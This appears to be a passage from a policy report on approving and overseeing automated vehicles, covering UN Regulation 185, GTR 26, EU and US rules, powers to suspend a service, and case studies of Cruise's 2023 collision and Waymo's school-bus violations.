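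| Who thought of these defeaters? | Cyclists and outside engineers found some, and a few remain open | The authors found them all and have answered them all |
| How many times did you run this test? | A full log, including abandoned runs | The report describes only the successful run |
| When did staff write these records? | As the work went on | Most carry dates from the fortnight before the audit |
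| What happened the last time someone objected to a release? | An example, with the objection and the decision | Nobody can remember an objection |

The assessor should check, in particular, how many times the developer ran each test. Suppose a test of 100 turns allows one failure. A van with a true failure rate of 3% per turn has a 19% chance of passing. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the best result, the chance rises to 66%. Every statement in the report would be true, so the assessor could discover the problem only from the log.

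An assessor should expect an assurance case to contain open problems. A developer that lists its unresolved doubts and limits the service because of them gives more reason for confidence than one that claims to have no doubts.

### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. They address mostly the same topics but belong to different treaties.

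Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement. A manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one country, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the effective date. The six months for objections run out at the end of that month. According to the United Nations notice, a country can also accept the regulation but give notice that it will not apply it from that date.

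Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. No vehicle can gain approval directly under a GTR. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member country should start the process of adopting all or part of the GTR into national law, and a country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

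UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* sets out what a manufacturer must provide:

- an audited SMS that covers the system's whole life cycle;
- test environments, including simulators, that meet criteria for credibility;
- evidence from simulation, track tests and road trials that the system poses no unreasonable risk, obeys traffic rules and drives at least as well as a competent human;
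- a device in each vehicle that stores safety-relevant data;
- continuous monitoring and reporting after deployment.

The safety case brings this evidence together. For the vans, the authority would audit the developer's SMS, examine the case and run some tests to confirm it. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations to fit vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

Mutual recognition saves the developer from repeating the process in every country, but it lets one authority decide for many countries. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements on the competence of approval authorities also apply to countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. The United Kingdom answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A country could therefore have to accept vans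 that none of its own officials could evaluate. A developer could also seek approval from the least demanding authority.

The rules give no numerical definition of "competent". Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, with no single approach presumed to be better. One developer might assume a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds, and another might assume 1.5 seconds. At 30 miles an hour, the second driver travels 33 feet further before braking, so an automated van that matches that driver could hit a cyclist whom the first would have avoided. An assessor should therefore settle the definition before reading any results.

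The list of road users is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and that some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. The regulation already lists animal behaviour among the things a system may encounter. The experts agreed to look at the proposal again.

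The drafters chose safety cases over a fixed set of tests largely because automated vehicles do different jobs. An authority can measure the brightness of any headlamp in the same way, but a van delivering parcels at 20 miles an hour and a lorry crossing a continent at night face different dangers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as avoiding a single "bright-line performance metric" in favour of a structured argument. The manufacturer has to identify the dangers of its own service, and the authority has to judge whether that list is complete.

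Authorities will need help to judge consistently. A guidance document should provide it, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date, about two months after Regulation 185 should take effect. Until the document is adopted, they will have to rely on drafts.

### The amendments proposed in October 2026

Experts met in Sydney in early October 2026 to plan the next phase of work on both texts. The group that will do this work holds its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. Everything below is therefore a proposal, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

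The European Commission proposed fleet recovery plans, which would let an assessor ask how the developer would clear 200 stopped vans from the streets. Tests of a single van do not cover this. The Commission also wants to separate the manufacturer's duties from the operator's. Approval under Regulation 185 covers a type of vehicle, so the assessor deals mainly with the manufacturer, but the parcel company employs the remote staff and cleans the cameras. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act already separates similar roles.

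The Commission's proposed criteria for classes of occurrence include thresholds for the change in speed during a crash in every category of vehicle. A single threshold cannot suit every category. If a 20-tonne lorry hits a stationary 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h and the two move on together, the car's speed changes by about 47 km/h but the lorry's by only 3.5 km/h. Under a threshold designed for cars, the lorry's crash would count as trivial.

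The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency considered approving the driving system as a separate unit, as authorities already do with tyres. Its developer could then sell one approved system to several van makers, and an authority would audit the developer directly. But a driving system's performance depends on the vehicle's brakes and the position of its cameras, and the paper acknowledges that the requirements would be hard to divide. It also warns that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility might be unclear. It suggests sharing the SMS requirements and still validating the system in a vehicle. This would account for the vehicle's effect on performance but would not settle who is legally responsible for a failure.

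Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems. Assessors can see little of how the single AI model in such a system decides, may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and may not find the cause of an accident. When a system has separate components, an assessor can test the planner by feeding it a false report of a cyclist, but an end-to-end model may have nowhere to insert one. Japan proposes to list the issues, discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and then amend the text. This may be difficult, because the new group's mandate requires proposals to be technology-neutral.

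The Netherlands proposed that authorities control AI through an audited management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid product-specific tests and re-approval of model updates. It would suit a developer that releases software every month. But the authority would no longer see each new model before it went on the road, so a bad update from a developer that had passed its audit could stay in use until monitoring detected the problem.

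The UK's list of defects is long, but most are easy to correct. Besides the reporting problems already described, it includes undefined terms such as "area of operation", wrong cross-references, a citation of "ISO 9001 Automotive" and no requirement to record remote termination. If someone switched off a van's driving system from a distance, the log might not show it.

A separate British paper points to a more serious weakness. Some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them, and some assessments correspond to no requirement. An authority might ignore a requirement that has no assessment, and a manufacturer could dispute a refusal based on an assessment that has no requirement. The paper asks whether to align, simplify, move or remove the whole section on assessment. Until that is settled, two careful authorities could check different things on the same van.

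Other proposals concern vehicles in which a person may take over. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the system to keep safe control until the person has taken over, and to move to a mitigated risk condition if the person does not respond in time.

Industry groups for carmakers and suppliers object to an earlier proposal that would require the same authority to certify a manufacturer's management systems and approve its vehicles. They say companies would have to get one management system approved two or three times. Repeated approvals would add costs, but an authority that has audited a manufacturer knows where to look for problems when it examines the vehicle. Accepting another authority's certificate would be a reasonable compromise if the authority approving the vehicle could also read the full audit report.

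### The European Union's thresholds

The EU's 2022 regulation combines a safety case with fixed tests. It covers vehicles that drive themselves within a defined area or along a set route, as well as automated valet parking, so it suits the parcel company's vans.

Some of its requirements are precise. At up to 60 km/h, a vehicle must avoid a cyclist who crosses in front of it in plain view at no more than 15 km/h. If something hides the cyclist, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. For a road user who moves into the vehicle's lane, the regulation requires the vehicle to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

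v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β is the braking the vehicle can achieve (6 m/s² for a van without passengers), ρ is the 0.1 seconds it takes to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full braking. If a van is closing on a cyclist at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, the result is 0.94 seconds. The van must therefore avoid any cyclist who swerves in front of it more than about 26 feet ahead, provided that the cyclist was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

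These thresholds are somewhat flexible, because a manufacturer may depart from the parameters if it documents its own and shows that they leave no unreasonable risk. The regulation also suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours but allows other measures. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the vans drive 500,000 hours a year, so the target allows one death in 20 years. By the rule of 3/n, the fleet would have to drive for 60 years without a death to demonstrate that it meets the target. The authority therefore has to judge a case even when the regulation gives a numerical target.

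The EU's small-series scheme, which Europalov describes, also limits manufacturers to registering 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 rules, and Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the limit has not applied to automated valet parking since 24 March 2026. It still applies to delivery vans, but the parcel company needs only 200 vans.

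### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve the vehicles before sale. None of those standards yet measures how well a computer drives. If the vans have ordinary controls and meet the existing standards, the developer can sell them without showing NHTSA a safety case, although a state may require a permit.

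A van without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption, because many standards assume a human driver. Some require a windscreen wiper or a display of the selected gear. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes proposals to remove such obstacles. It also explains a new kind of exemption that combines a permanent decision with an operating authorisation NHTSA can change later. The developer might begin with slow vans in one district and request broader permission as the evidence grows. A changeable authorisation suits an open system much better than conditions fixed for the life of the vehicle.

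NHTSA otherwise acts mainly after something has gone wrong. From June 2025 to July 2026, its follow-up on crash reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. These figures also cover driver-assistance systems, so they do not show how well NHTSA oversees driverless vehicles.

On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a docket for new guidance on automated driving, the first since 2017. Its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* says drafts will appear chapter by chapter. Possible subjects include safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and dealings with emergency crews. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and the guidance will be voluntary.

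Binding rules may follow. In a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), Transport Secretary Sean Duffy has called for mandatory SMSs and a national pilot programme that could override state laws. In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving. By law, it must state these in objective terms and provide objective test procedures. That will make it hard to copy GTR 26 into an American standard, even though the United States voted for it, because competent assessors can disagree about whether an argument is convincing. NHTSA could write an objective rule requiring every manufacturer to have a safety case, but compliance would not show whether the case was any good.

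### Taking permission away

Approval is based on the evidence available at the time, so an authority needs a way to reverse it. Under the 1958 agreement, a country that finds approved vehicles failing to conform tells the authority that approved them. That authority must have the problem corrected and can withdraw the approval. If the vehicles threaten road safety, the country can prohibit their sale and use in its territory in the meantime.

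Withdrawing a type approval mainly affects future sales. To stop 200 vans already in service, an authority needs the power to order a recall or restrict their operation. The EU's regulation leaves member states free to regulate how approved vehicles operate in traffic, so the power to act quickly may belong to a different office from the one that read the safety case. The two offices should exchange contact details, and practise using them, before a serious collision.

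Suspending a driverless fleet can also cause injuries, because human drivers replace it. In the invented case, the driverless vans injure 12 people a year and human-driven vans would injure 20. Suppose investigators suspect a new fault that injures four more people a year. The driverless total would be 16, still lower than with human drivers. If the fault injures 12 more, the total is 24 and suspension is safer. If the authority knows which manoeuvre exposes the fault, it could ban only that manoeuvre, which would be better still. When it does not know, or when the company has misled it, the case for stopping the whole fleet is much stronger, because the authority can no longer trust the figures behind the comparison.

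The authority should also say what would end a suspension. For the vans, it might require an agreed explanation of the cause, a correction that has passed tests chosen by the assessor, and a month of restricted service without a repeat. Without such conditions, the company may wait indefinitely, or the authority may restore the permit under political pressure before anyone has found the cause.

### Flexible cases or fixed tests

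Fixed tests are cheap, and a small authority can run them. They give every company the same target and produce results that a court can check. The results do not depend on how well a company writes, and a company that fails cannot easily dispute the result.

These tests also sample very little. If a van avoids a dummy cyclist in all ten runs of a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Developers may also design systems to pass a published test, as they do with a regression suite. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had cheated by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted.

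Safety cases can deal with dangers that no official list contains, such as cyclists with trailers on one company's routes, but they need a reader who can challenge them. At two hours a link, checking 59 links in the vans' case takes one assessor about three weeks. The developer releases a new version every month, so an authority responsible for ten such developers would need at least seven assessors for that check alone. The assessors would have to understand machine learning, and the companies they supervise would probably offer them higher salaries.

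Aviation shows what can happen when an authority is short of staff and relies on the manufacturer. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification to Boeing. A few dozen officials oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf, and the agency did not fully understand the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

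The two approaches work better together. Fixed tests can exclude plainly inadequate vehicles, leaving assessors more time for the dangers particular to each service. Some of the tests should vary without notice. China is moving towards combining the two approaches. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's national standards will add more detailed technical requirements to the GTR. GlobalAutoRegs says that the mandatory standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

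An authority without the staff to challenge an assurance case should not treat its lack of objections as approval. It could limit the developer to ten vans on easy streets until it has hired or borrowed people who can assess the case properly.

### Aviation, shipping and AI agents

Other sectors also have to choose whether to judge a process, an argument or a product. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposals in November 2025 on trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work with them. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting ARP6983, a standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning.

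Under its 2025 timetable, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) plans to introduce a voluntary code for autonomous ships, gather experience and then introduce a mandatory code. This lets authorities learn from real voyages before the mandatory code takes effect, but ships may operate for years under requirements that vary by country.

Developers of AI software agents mostly judge their own work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases for its models, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. This resembles the vans' release process, but without an approval authority at the end.

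| Sector | Who judges | What they examine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: EASA's AI proposals | EASA, before the product enters service | How the developer made and tested the AI, and how people work with it | Proposed November 2025; consultation ran until February 2026 |
| Aviation: SAE ARP6983 | Aviation authorities, if they accept the standard | The development process, from training data to the finished product | Still a draft at the end of 2025 |
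| Shipping: IMO code for autonomous ships | The country whose flag the ship flies | The planned operation, its risks and how people keep control | Voluntary code scheduled for May 2026; mandatory code planned for January 2032 |
| AI agents: OpenAI's safety cases | The developer | Evidence that the model is safe enough for the next stage of use | In use by November 2026; a company policy |

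## How agreement, accountability, failure response and change interact in deployed robotaxi services

A company can carry out each of the four activities in IEC 62853 and still fail if the results of one never reach the people responsible for the next. IEC says that the four work together and "each depends on the others". Public records are detailed enough to trace these dependencies at two American robotaxi services, Cruise in San Francisco after a collision in October 2023 and Waymo around school buses since autumn 2025.

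### What each activity passes to the others

Agreement is the basis of the other three activities. Unless the parcel company and the fire service have agreed how long a van may hold up a fire engine, nobody can tell whether a delay is a breach or what remedy the company owes. Accountability helps enforce the agreement, and it sustains public trust because the company has to explain what it planned and did. Failure response supplies the facts for that explanation and starts the work of preventing a repeat. Any change that follows may outdate the agreement, so the parties have to reopen it.

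| From | To | What it passes on | Example for the vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus building | The other three | Agreed purpose, limits and duties | No van holds up a fire engine for more than two minutes |
| Accountability achievement | Consensus building | Reasons to keep the agreement, and public trust in it | The company pays for a breach and publishes an explanation |
| Failure response | Accountability achievement | The facts of the failure and of the response | Times of the stop, the call for help and the recovery |
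| Failure response | Change accommodation | The cause, and the need to prevent a repeat | The van could not recognise a fire officer's hand signals |
| Change accommodation | Accountability achievement | A record of what the company changed | Version 5.3 recognises the signals |
| Change accommodation | Consensus building | Reasons to revise the agreement | The fire service can now direct the vans itself |

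The DEOS process, which came out of the Japanese research programme behind the standard, arranges this work in two linked cycles. Tokoro's slides for a 2010 symposium set out the steps. An anomaly or an unexpected failure during normal operation starts the failure cycle. Staff prevent the failure if they still can, limit the damage if they can't, and then analyse the cause. A new requirement or a change in the surroundings starts the change cycle, in which the stakeholders agree on a request for change and engineers design, implement, verify and test it. The failure cycle leads into the change cycle when the analysis of a failure results in a request for change.

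Tokoro first presented the two cycles, then pointed out that they lacked the two most important things, accountability after an incident and an agreement among the stakeholders. Without these, a company could run both cycles in private and correct every fault, while the people at risk learned nothing and had no say in whether the service should continue in the meantime.

Tokoro also explained why that last decision is so difficult. When a service has to continue during repair and modification, that work is very hard to separate from normal operation. If the system stayed fixed between repairs, engineers could assure each period separately in the conventional way. A robotaxi company that updates its cars overnight and sends them out in the morning is always operating, repairing and modifying its system.

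### Cruise and the collision of 2 October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and that car hit her too. Cruise describes the second impact as unavoidable. The car stopped, then moved again with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

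The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the collision for Cruise, found that the car's software had misclassified it as a side impact, according to Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*. The car therefore pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over is often a sensible way to get a damaged car out of traffic, but here the car's response to one failure caused a second and probably worse one.

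Cruise's staff met regulators the next day with a 45-second video that included the dragging. Electrek (2024) reports that regulators received only part of the video, which a later investigation attributed to internet connection problems. The staff relied on the video and did not describe the dragging in words. Cruise's first written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, so the connection problems explain only part of the omission.

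California's DMV said it learned of the car's second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained it had shown the whole video on 3 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC, which had voted in August to let Cruise charge fares across the city, suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers in driverless cars.

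Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. On 7 November it filed a recall covering 950 cars and corrected the software's response to collisions. It estimated that without the correction, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate the parcel company's fleet would have one such collision every one to ten years, so ordinary road tests of a new version would almost certainly miss the fault.

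### The investigation, the penalties and the end of the service

GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators and the press. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). Its report, published in January 2024, blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators (Fortune, 2024). Cruise accepted the report's conclusions and recommendations (Hill, 2024, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*).

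SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) took its headline from one finding of a law firm's investigation. That finding warrants caution because Cruise and its owner commissioned the investigation. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the law firm's report, suspected that most of the journalists whose coverage Luu had seen had not read the report.

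The company's report still served accountability, partly because Cruise could not choose who saw it. In a filing to the CPUC, Cruise (2024) recorded that an administrative law judge had ordered it to attach the report to its proposed settlement. Cruise had offered to pay $75,000, against a possible fine of $1.5 million. The authorities eventually imposed or agreed three penalties:

- $112,500 to the CPUC, in June 2024, for withholding information about the collision;
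- $1.5 million to NHTSA, in September 2024, for crash reports that omitted the dragging;
- $500,000 in an agreement with federal prosecutors, in November 2024, over the false report.

Cruise resumed some driving with people behind the wheel in 2024 but never restarted its driverless passenger service. On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. By then it had put more than $10 billion into Cruise.

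### How much of the loss came from the failure of accountability

The human driver's actions and the Cruise car's caused the pedestrian's injuries, and telling regulators everything the next morning would not have reduced those injuries. The three penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were all for what Cruise told the authorities or left out. They were tiny compared with GM's investment, so losing permission to operate mattered more.

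Cruise's engineers passed the cause of the failure to the people changing the software, and the correction was ready in about five weeks, so that part of the DEOS process worked. But Cruise then needed regulators to accept its evidence that the cars were safe to return, and it had just given them good reason to doubt its word. The breakdown between failure response and accountability therefore made it harder to get from change back to agreement. A company in that position may need an outsider to check even a sound correction.

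Dragging an injured person was probably enough by itself to justify suspending Cruise, since the DMV's order gave safety as a separate ground. An official who had seen the full video on 3 October might have acted sooner. Cruise also had little goodwill, because the city and its fire department had opposed the expansion of its service.

The technical failure was enough to stop the cars. The failure of accountability probably prolonged the suspension, and it contributed to the departure of the chief executive and several other senior managers. It is much harder to tell whether that failure also ended the service, and nobody can reliably quantify either cause's share. GM might have closed the costly business even without a scandal, or might have kept funding it if it had still had its permits and been earning fares.

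### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until children have got on or off. Waymo's cars also have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) reports that these two aims came into conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Cars waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as obstructing the bus.

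The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past it. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of the fault. NHTSA's inquiry began with a news report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that drove around a bus, also on 22 September, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been similar incidents.

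Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing buses. A safety committee approved an urgent correction on 30 October. Waymo began installing it in stages on 5 November and updated the last car on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo detected the problem, analysed it and changed the software, much as Tokoro's two cycles require.

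The school district in Austin, Texas, was collecting its own evidence from cameras on its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo told the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one case, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

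Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to pause service during school bus hours. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had paused service during those hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

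### What showed that the change had not worked

The district's evidence was not yet strong enough to support its November conclusion that the updates were "clearly not working". The 19 violations ran from 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo did not finish installing the correction until 17 November, so the five violations after its letter may have involved cars that still had the old software. The district still had good reason to object to the letter, because Waymo sent it on the day the installation began. If the letter had given the completion date, the district would have known when it could fairly judge the result.

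Better evidence came in December. The district reported another violation on December 1, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database. The district then lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* in School Transportation News, and the total had reached 24 by mid-January.

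That makes five violations in about five and a half weeks of school after the correction was complete. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, about eight would be expected, and five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in six. The correction might therefore have halved the rate or done nothing. But if it had removed 90% of violations, the chance of seeing five or more would be less than one in 500, so two months of data from one city were enough to rule out a nearly complete fix.

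One violation had a different cause from the fault in the recall. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports the preliminary finding that the assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. The car had been the first vehicle to stop, and five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

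Waymo may therefore have fixed the original software fault, as it claimed, while its cars continued to pass school buses for other reasons. The broader claim, that its cars remain stopped for school buses, was still false. The district listed 19 violations, but Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault, which also suggests that there were other causes. Even if all 12 were in Austin, the other seven violations either had another cause or had not led to a citation that Waymo linked to the fault. The company needed a safety performance indicator that counted every illegal pass, whatever the cause.

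### Whether the cars were worse than human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The Austin school district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 illegal passes would be about 0.7% of that half-year total. If its cars made up less than 0.7% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, they passed illegally at a higher rate than the average driver.

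Nobody outside Waymo and the government can complete this comparison, because it requires the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA requested that figure in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent in December 2025, but the answer is not public. Crash rates cannot replace it, because a car can have an excellent crash record overall and still drive past children getting off a bus.

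A school district official, quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026), complained that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because a ticket changes only one driver's behaviour, while a good software correction changes every car's. But shared software also makes delay more dangerous, since every car with the faulty version can repeat the mistake on the same morning.

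### Who decided whether service should continue

The district knew about the violations, and its students faced the risk, but it could only ask for a pause. The authorities with a role had quite different powers:

| Party | Action | Power over the service |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | Recorded violations, issued tickets and asked for a pause | None |
| NHTSA | Investigated and asked about restrictions | Can order a recall after a formal process |
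| NTSB | Investigated | Can only make recommendations |
| Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) | Began enforcing its permit rules on 28 May 2026 | Can now restrict, suspend or revoke permission to operate |
| Waymo | Changed the software and continued | Could pause or restrict the service at any time |

In practice, Waymo decided whether to comply with the district's demand. The tickets gave it little financial reason to do so. At $300 each, tickets for all 24 violations would have cost $7,200. Complying would have cost much more, because the demand covered more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours.

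Waymo had options between a full pause and normal service. It could have kept empty cars off streets with school bus stops at those hours, or required a second remote assistant to confirm that a car could pass a bus. It has used narrower restrictions for other faults. In 2026, according to NHTSA, it tightened its limits on operating in bad weather while it developed a software remedy for cars that drove into flooded roads. It also restricted motorway driving while working on a fault in construction zones, according to a separate NHTSA letter. These examples make its refusal in Austin harder to defend. Waymo did not tell Reuters why it had refused.

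The company can reply that it believed the fault was already corrected, and that the cars' sensors could still detect and avoid children while passing a bus. That argument was reasonable on 20 November, three days after the installation ended, but much weaker by mid-January, after five more violations and a test with the district's own buses.

Texas has since given a public authority, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV), the power to decide. The department can restrict a company's operations without revoking its permit (TxDMV, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*), which would suit a problem confined to school hours. It also takes complaints from the public (TxDMV, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026), so a school district could now send its videos there, although the department would still have to choose how many violations are too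 many.

### The school bus case in late 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the correction.

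This does not show that the cars got worse after the update. The update finished installing only about two months after the faulty release reached most of the fleet, so the period afterwards may simply have been longer. More people were also looking for violations by then. The total number of incidents would help, but NHTSA treats it as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

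Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. If Austin's cameras recorded no violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between then and the query, the rule of three (3/n) gives an upper limit of 0.15 violations a week, a tenth of the autumn 2025 rate. That would be good evidence that the later changes worked, at least in Austin. But violations can occur without citations, and many districts do not have a camera on every bus.

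The NTSB's investigation continues too, and includes a further incident on 25 March 2026, according to Audacy. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation, so it may not appear until early 2028. Waymo will probably have replaced the software many times by then, but the findings could still be useful on matters that outlast a software version, such as how the company trains remote assistants.

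### Whether following the standard would have changed the outcome

The two cases cannot establish that Waymo kept its service because it was more open than Cruise. Cruise's car seriously injured someone, while Waymo reported no collisions connected with school buses. The companies also had different owners and finances, and faced different state authorities. Both cases became public because something went wrong, so they do not show how often the four activities work well enough to prevent a scandal. Two American robotaxi companies are also a poor guide to delivery robots, ships or a country where an authority approves vehicles before they enter service.

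The cases can still help test what IEC 62853 would have required. A company in Cruise's position that followed the standard would have decided in advance who explains a collision to each regulator and what the explanation must include. IEC defines communication about dependability as a continual process that includes dialogue with other stakeholders, so playing a video and waiting for questions would not be enough. A written checklist could well have prevented the omission in the meetings. It would have been less likely to prevent the false report, because federal rules already required Cruise to report the crash accurately, and a company that breaks a legal duty may also break a voluntary standard.

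Following IEC 62853 would have changed Waymo's dealings with the school district more than its engineering, because Waymo was already monitoring its cars, analysing failures and correcting software. Under the standard, the district would count as a stakeholder, and the violations after the correction would be a reason to reopen the agreement with it. The two sides might have agreed on a limited restriction while Waymo tested its cars with the district's buses.

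Waymo and the district might also have failed to agree, and Waymo could then have listened carefully to the district, recorded its objections and kept driving. A company can reduce this problem by agreeing, before service begins, on the conditions for a pause. For example, the parcel company and a school district could agree that two illegal passes in a month would keep the vans away from school bus stops until both parties had reviewed the recordings. They could also name someone outside the company to decide whether the vans should return if the two disagreed.
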